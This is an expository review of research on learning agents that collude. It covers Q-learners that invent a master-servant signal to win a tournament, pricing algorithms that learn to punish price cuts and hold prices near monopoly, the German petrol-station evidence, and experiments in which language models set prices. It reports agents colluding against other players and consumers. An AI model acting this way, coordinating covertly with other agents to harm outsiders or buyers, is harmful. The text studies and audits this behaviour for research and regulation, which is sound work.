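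The learners could not send messages and did not know whom they were facing. They used Q-learning with a separate entry for every possible history of the current match, so they could respond only to moves in that match. Goodman deducted 3 points per opponent from the learners' scores, because otherwise they could win by defecting in the last round.

In matches of more than five rounds, the learners reliably found ways to win together. One became what Goodman calls the master and the other the servant. The master defected in the first round and cooperated in the second. From then on, the servant cooperated even when the master defected. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Compared with mutual cooperation, each round in which the servant cooperated and the master defected lowered the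 pair's total by one point but gave the master two more, which helped it win the prize for both. Against the other players, the servant defected often enough to keep them from winning.

The master's opening works as a signal because none of the five programs would make those two moves against a player that cooperates in the first round. Four of them start by cooperating, and the fifth never cooperates. Only the servant needed to recognize its partner, since the master played the same moves against its servant as against the forgiving version of tit-for-tat.

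The learners shared the prize, which rewarded them for helping each other by design, so the help isn't emergent in the sense used for the other cases. But nobody gave them the signal or the two roles. Training was also unstable because a winning pair could increase its prize by letting the others score more, which narrowed its lead until a small change in play lost it the tournament.

All the winning pairs signalled with the same opening, whereas each pair of Hanabi agents invented its own signal. The two roles could have swapped signals and still recognised each other, but the wrong first move would have lost them points against the fixed programs. The rest of the field thus determined the signal, and masters and servants from separate runs could often win together. Goodman reports that 85% of 20 runs had at least one master and servant combination that could win. Of the pairings between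 those runs, 58% worked whichever run supplied the master.

### When a convention becomes a clique

A low score with strangers is poor evidence of a clique. The self-play agents in Hanabi lost nearly all their points with partners from other runs, but they followed the same policy with every partner and favoured no one. When a stranger misread a hint, both players lost. Goodman's agents often did well in cross-play, yet they helped each other at the expense of the other five players. Cross-play shows how widely agents share a convention, but identifying a clique requires looking at how they treat those who don't share it.

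A more informative test is whether an agent changes its behaviour according to its partner, and whether its group gains from the outsider's loss. Goodman's servant meets both conditions. It could cooperate with anyone, but it cooperated throughout only with the master, and its team collected the points of the players it held back. The servant responded to the opening signal rather than to the teammate itself, so an outsider that copied the opening would presumably have received the same help. The tag-based models had the same weakness, since free riders could get help by carrying the right tag.

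A harmless misunderstanding can still produce a clique if agents choose their partners. In the signalling game of Fulker and colleagues, agents stopped visiting those with incompatible codes. If the Hanabi agents had been able to pick partners by past scores, they would probably have returned to those from their own training run. The same could happen with Gemini 3 Pro, which in Cat & Dog understood its own copies better than it understood other models.

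The distinction also affects the remedy. Training with varied partners or using a shared method such as Other-Play helps an agent that lacks the skill to deal with strangers, but neither removes a reason to exclude strangers. If a servant and its master still share the prize, training the servant with a wider range of opponents might only make it better at telling its master from everyone else.

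## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Goodman's master and servant helped each other because they shared a prize, but rival sellers' pricing programs are each rewarded only for their own firm's profit. Calvano and colleagues still found that two such programs learned to keep prices well above the competitive level, without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate. One explanation is that the programs learn to punish price cuts, and another is that they make the same mistake at the same time.

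### Two sellers and a forced price cut

In the experiment, the two sellers offer slightly different products. If one raises its price, some of its customers switch to the rival, some buy nothing, and others stay. In every round, both sellers simultaneously choose one of 15 prices, ranging from a little below the competitive level to a little above the monopoly level, which maximises joint profit. Both use Q-learning, the table-based rule for learning from reward, and each sees the two prices from the previous round. A seller's table has 3,375 entries, one for each of the 15 prices it can choose after each of the 225 (15 × 15) possible pairs of previous prices.

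At first the sellers choose at random. The chance of a random choice after t rounds is e^(−βt). In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so the chance is still 67% after 100,000 rounds but only 2% after a million. A session ends when neither seller has changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured the result by the profit level:

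Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller after learning, π_N is the profit at the competitive outcome (the Nash equilibrium of a single round), and π_M is the profit at the monopoly price. For example, if π_N is 100, π_M is 150 and π is 142.5, then Δ is 0.85.

That was the average in the main experiment. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, Δ lay between 0.70 and 0.90. Both sellers charged the same constant price in 28% of sessions. In the rest, they settled on two different prices or cycled through several.

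To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues took the sellers' final strategies and forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. Both then followed their strategies again. The rival cut its price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. The seller forced to cut its price made extra profit for one round, but in more than 95% of cases it lost more than that in the rounds that followed.

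Sellers that see each other's last price can learn such a strategy by trial and error. A seller that keeps its price high after its rival undercuts it earns little, so it learns to respond with a low price. The rival then earns little in the rounds after its cut, and the estimated value of cutting in its own table falls. Calvano and colleagues never saw a permanent price war. If the sellers had responded to cuts that way, a random choice during learning would soon have started a war and left both stuck in it.

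If this explanation is right, sellers that can't remember a price cut, or that ignore the future, should fail to collude. Sellers without memory did earn only slightly more than the competitive profit. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future profits counted for much less, Δ fell to 0.16. Even this figure overstates the collusion, because rounding the competitive price up to the next available price can by itself produce a Δ of 0.12.

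Additional sellers made collusion harder but did not end it. Δ was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. When three sellers explored for longer, they reached about 0.75. Unequal costs had a modest effect. When one seller's cost was a quarter of the other's, Δ was still 0.71.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

Before this experiment, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) had let Q-learners choose how much to produce. Calvano and colleagues point out that the learners with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than the others, although they could not have been punishing anyone. Calvano and colleagues suspected that these learners had failed to learn the best strategy. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, showed how two learners can keep failing in the same way at the same time, which they call spontaneous coupling.

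Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each have 2 dollars and can put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the two split it equally. With g = 1.8, each gets 3.6 if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, that player gets 1.8 and the other gets 3.8. Investing is the cooperative choice, but defecting pays 0.2 more whatever the other player does.

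Each player's table has two entries, one for cooperating and one for defecting, so neither player can respond to what the other did last. The run below uses a simplified learning rule, in which a player moves its estimate for the action it took halfway towards the reward it received and ignores future rewards. Both players start with an estimate of 3.60 for cooperation, because they have been cooperating for a long time, and 2.80 for defection. In round 1, Alice defects at random. After that, both players always choose the action with the higher estimate.

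| Round | Alice | Bob | Alice's estimates (cooperate / defect) | Bob's estimates (cooperate / defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3.60 / 2.80 | 3.60 / 2.80 |
| 1 | defects | cooperates | 3.60 / 3.30 | 2.70 / 2.80 |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | 2.70 / 3.30 | 2.70 / 3.30 |
| 3 | defects | defects | 2.70 / 2.65 | 2.70 / 2.65 |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | 3.15 / 2.65 | 3.15 / 2.65 |
| 5 | cooperates | cooperates | 3.38 / 2.65 | 3.38 / 2.65 |

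Alice defects, Bob defects in return, and after a brief conflict both go back to cooperating. Bob switched to defecting only because cooperating had just earned him 1.8, although the sequence looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. By the end of round 2, each has exploited the other once, so their estimates are identical and they switch together from then on. When both defect in round 3, their estimates for defecting drop, but their estimates for cooperating stay at 2.70 because neither tries it. Cooperating then looks better to both at once, and neither learns what it would earn by cooperating alone.

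Banchio and Mantegazza used a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.5, so a single random defection changed little in their simulations. Alice had to defect at random many times before her estimate for defecting exceeded her estimate for cooperating. Once she defected regularly, Bob soon followed, and the rest of the cycle was the same.

They then worked out when these cycles persist. Their first result assumes that both players start with the same estimates and that each step of learning is very small. Each player picks an action at random with a constant probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate. If

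ε ≥ 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

the players always end up defecting. Below that threshold, some starting estimates lead to defection. Others lead to a point where both actions look equally good and the players cooperate at least half the time. (One sentence in the paper's discussion says that cooperation needs a high enough exploration rate, the reverse of the proposition.) With g = 1.8, the threshold is 67%, far above the 10% or less that is usual for Q-learners. With g = 1.1, it is just under 10%, so ordinary exploration is enough to make the players defect.

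More random choices help because they speed up learning about the action a player currently avoids. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that the underlying cause of cooperation is the difference in speed between learning about that action and learning about the one the player usually takes. In any prisoner's dilemma, two identical learners that start with equal estimates can get stuck in partial cooperation for some range of unequal learning rates across actions. But if every player in a game has a dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponents do, a learner that updates all its estimates at the same rate learns its dominant action. This holds however the opponents learn, provided that every combination of their actions keeps occurring with at least some fixed probability.

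One way to equalise the rates is to tell each player what the other action would have earned. In round 3 of the run above, cooperating against a defector would have earned 1.8. If both players had updated their estimates for cooperating with that number, the estimates would have fallen from 2.70 to 2.25, and both would have kept defecting. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, the same mechanism explains the results of a simulation by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. Sellers that updated only their estimate for the price they had charged ended up with high prices, while sellers that updated their estimates for every price competed.

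### Telling punishment from coupling

The forced price cut separates the two explanations if the programs stop learning before the test. If Bob's table had been frozen before round 1, he would still have valued cooperation at 3.60 and ignored Alice's defection. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' experiment responded even though their strategies were fixed, so they had learned this response. If learning continues during the test, coupled learners can also react to a price cut, and the test may be misleading.

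After one seller was forced to make a small price cut, both sellers went below the forced price in the next round before their prices recovered. This is further evidence of punishment, because a system that merely drifted back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first. Across different learning settings, harsher punishment also went with higher profit.

Another test is whether a program could earn more by changing its strategy while its rival's stays the same. A coupled player always could, since defecting earns 0.2 more in every round. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, both sellers were using a best response in half of the sessions, and on average a seller gave up only 0.2% of its possible payoff. This finding and the low profits of sellers without memory make punishment the better explanation for their result.

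It was very rare for the threats to be credible in every possible situation, but the sellers lost less than 2% on average across all situations by not choosing their best response.

All these tests require access to the programs. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that, from the outside, a coupled market looks just like one where firms punish each other but can't observe each other perfectly. The distinction still affects what a regulator should do, because a ban on using rivals' past prices would remove the information firms need to punish each other but would change nothing for Alice and Bob, who never had that information.

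### Random choices and matching moves

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, worked out how the outcome depends on the way the programs experiment. In their model, each of two sellers averages all the rewards it has received from a high price and from a low one, without modeling a rival. Each earns b if both charge the high price and d if both charge the low price. If their prices differ, the one with the lower price earns 1 and the other earns nothing, with 1 > b > d > 0. Douglas and colleagues say that the sellers have learned to collude if, from some point on, the high price always has the better average for both.

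Let h be the share of a seller's high-price rounds in which its rival also charged the high price, and let l be the corresponding share for the low price. The high price has averaged b·h, and the low price (1 − l) + d·l. The high price therefore looks better if

b·h + (1 − d)·l > 1

With b = 0.8 and d = 0.2, the share of the seller's high prices that the rival matched and the share of its low prices that the rival matched must add up to more than 1.25 for the seller to wrongly conclude that the high price is better. For example, if the rival matched 70% of the high prices and 60% of the low ones, the high price averages 0.56 and the low price 0.52, so the seller makes this mistake. When the sellers' choices are unrelated, the shares add up to 1, which is never enough. Douglas and colleagues proved that collusion requires the sellers' choices to be positively correlated.

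The method of experimenting determines how often the choices match. In each case below, two sellers play the game repeatedly without end.

| How the sellers experiment | Further assumptions | Do they learn to collude? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of a random choice | The chance is above zero for both | Never |
| Permanent randomness of other kinds | Both sellers' choice probabilities settle down, and none falls below a fixed minimum | Never |
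| Random trial period, then one price for ever | Both trials last equally long | Sometimes, but the probability falls exponentially with the length of the trial |
| Chance of a random choice shrinks by a constant factor each round | Both start fully random and shrink at the same rate | Sometimes |
| No randomness | Both use the same rule, try each price at least once and ignore the order of past rewards | Always |

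For the shrinking chance, Douglas and colleagues have only an approximate result, which is that collusion is likely if the chance shrinks slowly and d/b is below about one quarter. The last result holds because two identical programs with identical histories always make the same choice. Neither ever undercuts the other, so they only compare the reward when both charge the high price with the reward when both charge the low price, and the first is higher.

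Two firms would rarely run the same program from the same moment, so Douglas and colleagues also simulated sellers that differed. Both sellers used upper confidence bounds, a standard method without randomness that adds a bonus to the estimated payoff of any action it has seldom tried. Collusion emerged in 41% of 73,000 runs in which the sellers' bonuses differed in size, and in 38% of 71,000 runs in which one seller started up to 99 rounds before the other. Small changes in the payoffs could determine whether the sellers colluded, with no obvious pattern. In a market with 100 prices, identical sellers using this method chose the highest price available, but random variation in demand generally brought their prices down.

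Sellers that make random choices at a constant rate never learn to collude here, but in Banchio and Mantegazza's model they can if that rate is below a threshold. This is probably because the two kinds of learner update their estimates differently. Banchio and Mantegazza's learners give each new result for an action the same weight, so their estimates for rarely tried actions lag behind. The sellers here average all past rewards, so the tenth trial of an action counts for a tenth of its estimate and the thousandth for a thousandth. Rarely tried actions therefore get larger corrections per trial, which roughly offsets their rarity and brings the learning rates closer to the equal rates that prevent coupling.

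### Learners that cannot collude

Nisan and Zerah (2026) looked for a property that rules out collusion whichever method a program uses. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, they proved that low external regret isn't enough. A program has low external regret if, in the long run, it does about as well as the best single price would have done against the same rival prices. In a market with two identical sellers where customers always buy from one of them, some programs with low external regret reach arbitrarily high prices.

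They propose a different requirement. Suppose that, in at least 95% of the rounds so far, one particular lower price would have earned a seller more than the price of 10. The price of 10 is then empirically dominated at a tolerance of 5%. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for any small share of rounds you name, there is a tolerance at which it eventually plays dominated actions in no more than that share. This must hold whatever its opponents do. The requirement only limits how often a learner plays actions that have almost always been worse than some other particular action, whereas many earlier guarantees concern average earnings.

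The main theorem covers any finite game in which all the players are domination-avoiding. An action is eliminated if it is always worse than some other single action. This leaves opponents with fewer replies, which may make other actions always worse, so those are eliminated too, and the process repeats. The share of rounds in which the players use any eliminated action goes to zero. Banchio and Mantegazza had proved a similar result for learners that update all actions at the same rate and explore at random with a small constant probability.

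Nisan and Zerah applied the theorem to two identical sellers in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues. The available prices must include the competitive price or prices on both sides of it, with gaps no larger than e. Every price more than 2e from the competitive price is crossed out. If the competitive price is 3 and the available prices are 0.10 apart, domination-avoiding sellers charge between 2.80 and 3.20 in nearly all rounds.

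The class includes many standard methods, such as always choosing the best response to the opponent's past behaviour, and multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions that have done well. A program can remember past prices and stay in the class if it runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each of a finite number of situations. Nisan and Zerah therefore conclude that memory alone doesn't explain the collusion in the pricing experiment. Those Q-learners fall outside the class because they count future profits, so they can reject a price cut that raises profit now but leads to a price war later.

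Methods without foresight can also fall outside the class. Alice and Bob looked no further than the current reward, yet in round after round they chose an action that paid 0.2 less than the alternative. Identical sellers without randomness also keep choosing the high price although the low one would always earn more. The theorem therefore excludes both routes to collusion, but only if both sellers use a method from the class. A firm that can profit from a far-sighted program has little reason to use such a method.

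### Which equilibrium survives

Far-sighted sellers usually have many equilibria available, from permanent competition to near-monopoly. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, ask which of them a learning process will settle on. Their players are more sophisticated than Q-learners. Each holds a belief about how the others will act in every situation and chooses a nearly best response, taking future payoffs into account. After a long stretch of play, a player may test its belief against what it observed. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the player still replaces it with probability

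ξ^f(V)

where ξ is a small number, V is the long-run payoff the player expects, and f is a positive function that increases with V. Players that expect to do well therefore rarely change their minds. Take ξ = 0.01 and f(V) = V. In an equilibrium worth 1 to each of two firms, each drops a correct belief after 1% of its tests. In another, worth 3 to one firm and 0.5 to the other, the first firm almost never drops its belief but the second does so 10% of the time. The second equilibrium breaks down more easily, although its total payoff is higher.

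The first theorem generalises this to games with finitely many situations and actions, provided that the players' signals reveal enough about one another's behaviour and the learning settings are suitable. As random changes and testing errors become rare, the players spend nearly all their time close to equilibria that maximise the lowest f(V) among the players. If all players use the same f, this favours the worst-off player. If their functions differ, a player that is quicker to abandon its beliefs can push the process towards equilibria that give it a higher payoff.

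In the second theorem, players see noisy public signals of past play and remember a fixed number of them. If the learning settings stay the same, a longer memory never lowers the selected minimum and may raise it, because players can then sustain more kinds of agreement.

The third theorem concerns firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and all use the same f. If they are patient enough, remember enough and observe the market accurately enough, every long-run outcome is collusive under suitable learning settings. Even the least profitable firm earns more than the competitive benchmark, and if the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. No firm aims at joint profit, but collusive equilibria last because no firm in them is dissatisfied enough to experiment. However, the theorem describes a limit in which experiments are extremely rare,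 so the firms might take a very long time to reach collusion.

### How long the sellers need

Slow learning is also the main practical objection to the pricing experiment. Calvano and colleagues report that the sellers needed 850,000 rounds on average to learn, for settings in the middle of the range they tested. That is about 19 months if prices change once a minute, and more than 2,300 years if they change once a day. A real market is unlikely to stay the same for that long. When another seller entered and left at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average, Δ fell below 0.60 and price cuts became profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

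Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue. They chose a simple, slow method and let it explore for as long as necessary to see what it would eventually learn. Prices also began to rise long before the strategies had settled. The experiment shows that punishment can emerge from trial and error, but not how soon it would emerge with the software that firms use.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses price data for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that used it, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large those changes were and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as a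 user if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

Better-run stations might both adopt software and earn more, so comparing adopters with non-adopters could overstate the software's effect. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that a brand's decision does not depend on conditions at a single station. By this estimate, adoption raised the margin between retail and wholesale prices by 0.8 cents per litre, or about 9%.

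The comparison between types of market says more about competition:

| Market (by postcode) | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents per litre, about 38% |

If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand or wholesale prices better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Margins began to rise only about a year after both competing stations had adopted the software. Around the same time, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive of the two stations also undercut its rival less often. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs had learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

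This fits punishment better than coupling, since the stations responded specifically to price cuts. But a programmer could also have written a rule to match price cuts, and nobody outside the firms knows which methods the software used. The year's delay is harder to explain by a fixed rule, which should have worked from the start. The delay doesn't match the Q-learners either, because a station would have to reconsider its price every 37 seconds to fit their 850,000 rounds into a year. If the stations did learn to collude, their software must have learned in far fewer rounds than the sellers in the experiment. For stations that adopted the software in mid-2017, the data cover only about six months after margins began to rise, so we can't tell whether the high margins lasted.

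## What changes when learning agents keep the same partner

The operator of an online marketplace can often decide which sellers compete with each other. Arslan and colleagues tested whether that decision changes the prices that learning agents reach. Earlier Q-learning experiments had always kept the same sellers together throughout training, so nobody knew how much this contributed to the high prices. Economists had asked a similar question about people, and usually answered that only a partner who stays can punish the other.

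### Cooperation among strangers

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that self-interested players who keep changing partners can sustain cooperation if others punish a defector after the cheated partner has moved on. This can work even if each player knows only its own experience. Anyone who meets a defector defects against all later partners, who then do the same, until defection spreads back to the player who started it.

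Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, tested this threat on students who played a prisoner's dilemma for money. Mutual cooperation earned each player 20 cents and mutual defection 10, while a defector facing a cooperator earned 30 and the cooperator nothing. After each round, the game had a 90% chance of continuing. Cooperating throughout is then worth 200 cents on average, while defecting against a fixed partner who never forgives is worth 30 + 9 × 10 = 120. In a group of 14 that is re-paired every round, the first defector keeps meeting people nobody has cheated yet, which raises the value of defecting to about 162. This is still less than 200, so cooperation can be an equilibrium even among strangers.

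The threat also has to be credible, because a cheated player could slow the spread of defection by continuing to cooperate. With these payoffs, passing the defection on is the better choice in any group of up to 30. In large groups, cheated players may prefer to keep cooperating unless there is some way to end the punishment, such as a random signal that everyone sees and takes as the cue to start cooperating again. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that contagious punishment can work in a large population without extreme patience and that it survives small amounts of noise. But Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement*, point out that classic models such as Kandori's leave out noise. This omission matters for learning programs that explore at random, because they often defect by accident.

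The students did not reach the cooperative equilibrium when they changed partners. In the first round, 48% of those in fixed pairs and 43% of those with changing partners cooperated, which was not a significant difference. Over whole sessions, the rates were 55% and 7.5%, and in the second half of the sessions they were 63% and 4.5%. When Duffy and Ochs switched a cooperative group to random pairing, cooperation dropped immediately, and it rose just as quickly when they switched a group the other way. Groups of 6 with changing partners cooperated no more than groups of 14. Telling players what their new partner had done in the previous round didn't help much, and cooperation stayed below 20%.

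In three further sessions, the students first said how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would cooperate themselves. Between 50% and 79% of each group named a number, which averaged 8. The other three to seven students in each group said they would never cooperate. One such player is enough to start contagion, which probably explains why cooperation collapsed so quickly even though most students were willing to cooperate under some conditions.

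The evidence from games with more than two players is less clear. In a review that Duffy and Ochs cite, Andreoni and Croson compared several experiments in which people paid into a common pool and found no consistent effect of keeping the same group together.

Students in fixed pairs always saw what their partner had done and could retaliate, so their extra cooperation may have come entirely from the threat of punishment. Testing whether a fixed partner matters without that threat requires an experiment in which retaliation is impossible.

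### Four sellers and forty runs

Arslan and colleagues used four pricing agents and the market from Calvano and colleagues' experiment, with 33 available prices. In the fixed condition, agent A always competes with B, and C with D. In the shuffled condition, a random draw forms new pairs at the end of every episode, which lasts 50 rounds on average. Shuffled agents therefore have time to punish a partner before the pair splits, unlike the students who changed partners every round.

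The experiment also varied whether sellers saw their rival's last price and whether they could exchange short text messages, making eight combinations in all. The researchers ran each combination five times, for a total of 40 runs. They grouped the runs into five blocks, each with one run of every combination, and started all eight runs in a block from identical agents. Each run had 16 markets operating side by side for 8,000 rounds.

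Each agent combines a Q-learning table with a small language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. The language model is too weak to override the table's preferred price, so this part of the study is about Q-learners. The messages made no detectable difference. In a check on one block, the language model wrote the same sentence regardless of market conditions.

Before the first of the 40 runs, Arslan and colleagues registered their hypotheses, statistical tests and a frozen copy of the code, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Only a few of their findings come from these registered tests. Others come from post hoc comparisons, which they chose after seeing data, or from exploratory experiments that they added later. They wrote down predictions for most of these experiments in advance.

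### Higher profits with a fixed partner

In the main registered test, keeping the same partner raised the profit level Δ, averaged over eight checkpoints during training, by 0.27 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35). Δ is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at joint monopoly. Average Δ was higher with the same partner in all twenty pairs of matching runs.

Splitting the result by what the sellers could see is post hoc:

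| | Fixed partner | Shuffled | Difference | Difference at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's price visible | 0.69 | 0.43 | +0.25 | +0.15 (−0.13 to 0.46) |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.53 | 0.23 | +0.30 | +0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) |

All sellers started at 0.39, about the level of random play. When prices were hidden, sellers with a fixed partner rose above that level and those whose partners changed fell below it, so part of the difference is that changing partners makes sellers compete harder.

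The contrast between the two rows was wider in exploratory runs of a million rounds, in which the table alone set the price. With visible prices, shuffled sellers nearly caught up, ending at 0.79 against 0.86 for fixed pairs. With hidden prices, they ended at 0.06, close to full competition, while fixed pairs reached 0.65. A fixed partner therefore seems necessary for the rise when prices are hidden, but seems mainly to speed it up when they are visible. The comparison between the rows is imperfect because hiding the rival's price also reduces the number of situations in the table.

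These results don't show that a marketplace should shuffle its sellers. Arslan and colleagues did not model what shuffling would cost, and sellers that see each other's prices might eventually collude even if shuffled.

### High prices without punishment

When sellers couldn't see their rivals' prices, fixed pairs still settled on a higher average price (1.66) than shuffled pairs (1.58). The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. This comparison is also post hoc. It rules out punishment by the partner or the wider group as the explanation, because sellers can't respond to price cuts that they can't see and that their tables don't record.

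Most of these prices were not in equilibrium. In 80% of the tested situations for fixed pairs, and 60% for shuffled ones, a seller would have earned more immediately by cutting its price four steps, and its rival would not have responded. An audit that looked only for retaliation would find nothing wrong in this market, even though most of the prices would fail a check for missed profits.

The sellers with hidden prices hadn't discovered that undercutting was profitable, but high prices can occur without either threats or such mistakes. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) found a pair of pricing strategies that contain no explicit threat and lead to near-monopoly prices, yet form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither seller could do better by switching to another strategy.

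### Separating punishment from a best response

When sellers do see each other's prices, the usual test for punishment is to force one seller to cut its price and watch how the other responds. But a seller that isn't punishing its rival also lowers its price when undercut, because a lower price is now the most profitable. If both charge the monopoly price and one cuts its price by four steps, a seller that only maximises its profit in the current round lowers its own by one.

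Arslan and colleagues therefore subtract this ordinary response. They freeze both sellers' strategies, let prices settle, and run the market on twice, once with a forced cut and once without. The raw score E adds up, over the next 25 rounds, how many price steps lower the rival goes after the cut than it does without it. A second score, E_myopic, is the same sum for a simulated seller that sees the same prices and always makes the best one-round response. The corrected measure is

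E_net = E − E_myopic

For fixed pairs with visible prices and no messages, subtracting E_myopic (3.38) from E (6.99) leaves 3.61, so ordinary competition accounted for 48% of what looked like punishment. For shuffled pairs with messages, the same correction reduced the raw score from 5.16 to −2.04, which means the rival responded less than a seller maximising only its current profit would.

A slow reaction shouldn't count as punishment either. Suppose that the best response is to cut by two steps for one round, and a sluggish seller cuts by one step for two rounds. Both responses add up to 2, so E_net is zero. Arslan and colleagues proved a general version. If the rival's price is a delayed or smoothed copy of the best response, multiplied by a factor G, then over a long enough period

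E_net = (G − 1) · E_myopic

A seller that cuts twice as much as the best response has G = 2 and a positive score. But overreacting is not necessarily a strategy, so a positive score doesn't prove punishment. The formula also fails if a seller responds to an average of several past prices. The researchers therefore used two simulated sellers, one that responds to the last price and one that responds to the last five, and required the result to be the same for both.

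The registered test of whether a fixed partner increases punishment was inconclusive. The two versions gave differences of +1.48 (interval −1.50 to 4.75) and +1.36 (interval −1.25 to 4.50). These data are consistent with no effect and also with an effect of 4, the smallest that the researchers considered important. The test had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The measure also had a flaw that made E_net too low. The sellers' tables sort prices into only four bands, and in 43% of the tests with visible prices, the forced cut stayed within one band. The rival couldn't detect these cuts, but the simulated seller could. A post hoc correction raised the first estimate only slightly, to +1.72.

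More training might have resolved this. In the million-round runs with visible prices, nine of ten ended with a complete pattern of price cut and recovery, before any correction for ordinary responses. Sellers with shuffled partners learned the pattern as well as those with fixed partners. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports that learned punishments made one-round price cuts unprofitable in 36% of simulations, with algorithms that can reach collusion within 50,000 rounds. Where punishment didn't protect the high prices, a price cut typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

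### One partner or several

To check whether the language model contributed to the rise, Arslan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the table alone. A fixed partner raised Δ by 0.31 (0.27 to 0.34) in these exploratory runs, with an increase in all 25 new blocks.

The researchers meant to give each agent one permanent partner, but a programming mistake caused the pairs to be drawn separately in each of the 16 markets, so an agent had about three permanent partners at once. Compared with full shuffling, having about three permanent partners raised Δ by only 0.05, with an interval that includes zero (−0.07 to 0.17). Having a single permanent partner raised it by 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33). Both figures come from just five blocks.

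How long a pairing lasts seems to matter less than how many partners an agent has. Prices fell as far when partners changed with a probability of only a quarter at the end of each episode as they did under full shuffling. Shuffling made no difference in a population of two agents, where it always returns the same partner (−0.03, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.02).

One explanation is coupling: two learners' estimates rise together because both learn from the same events. Another is that an agent keeps a single table of estimates for all its partners, and so learns the best response to their average behaviour. If one partner has raised its price while two others still charge little, a high price earns the agent little on average, so the agent stops charging it.

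Arslan and colleagues chose coupling as their candidate after seeing four of the five blocks, then wrote down fifteen predictions before the runs or analyses that tested them. Seven held, one held in part, four failed, and three had no usable test. These counts are based only on whether each result went in the predicted direction. When the researchers also required the intervals to support the prediction, only one held at five blocks.

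If coupling explains the effect, keeping the same partner should not raise the prices of a learner that updates its estimates for every price at once, because such a learner should not couple. A fixed partner did not raise those prices, but they stayed further above the competitive level than predicted. Coupled partners should also develop similar tables. They did when prices were hidden, though about half of the extra similarity in the 25 later blocks also appeared between agents that had never met. The explanation based on average behaviour fits many of the same results, and the experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

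### Putting trained sellers with new opponents

If sellers adapt to one particular partner, their profits should fall when that partner is replaced. In another registered test, Arslan and colleagues re-paired the trained sellers from the fixed condition, matching A with C and B with D. Δ fell by 0.18 on average. It fell by 0.33 where prices were visible, but only 0.02 where they were hidden and a seller could not react to its partner.

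Shuffled sellers lost almost nothing in the same test, but they had already met all the others during training. The researchers therefore ran an exploratory test with true strangers, using the table alone and visible prices. Sellers from fixed pairs lost 0.28 and shuffled sellers lost 0.18. Since the shuffled sellers lost about two thirds as much without having had a fixed partner, most of the loss may come from meeting a stranger. The difference of 0.10 has an interval from −0.07 to 0.26, so the test doesn't show that sellers from fixed pairs had adapted to one particular partner.

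The loss may also depend on the learning method. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) reports that Q-learning can produce pricing policies that keep colluding with an opponent playing the best response to them. Policies trained with upper confidence bounds colluded with their training partners, but a best-responding opponent could often exploit them.

### When a language model sets the price

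In their final exploratory experiments, Arslan and colleagues removed the table and asked untrained language models to choose prices. Each model read its own last 30 rounds before every choice. Shuffled models changed partners every round. The table below shows Δ over the last 100 of 500 rounds.

| Model | Rival's price in the prompt | Fixed partner | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 0.46 | 0.08 |
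| Qwen2.5 7B, repeated | No | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | No | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, repeated | Yes | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Yes | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2-7B | No | 0.84 | 0.84 |

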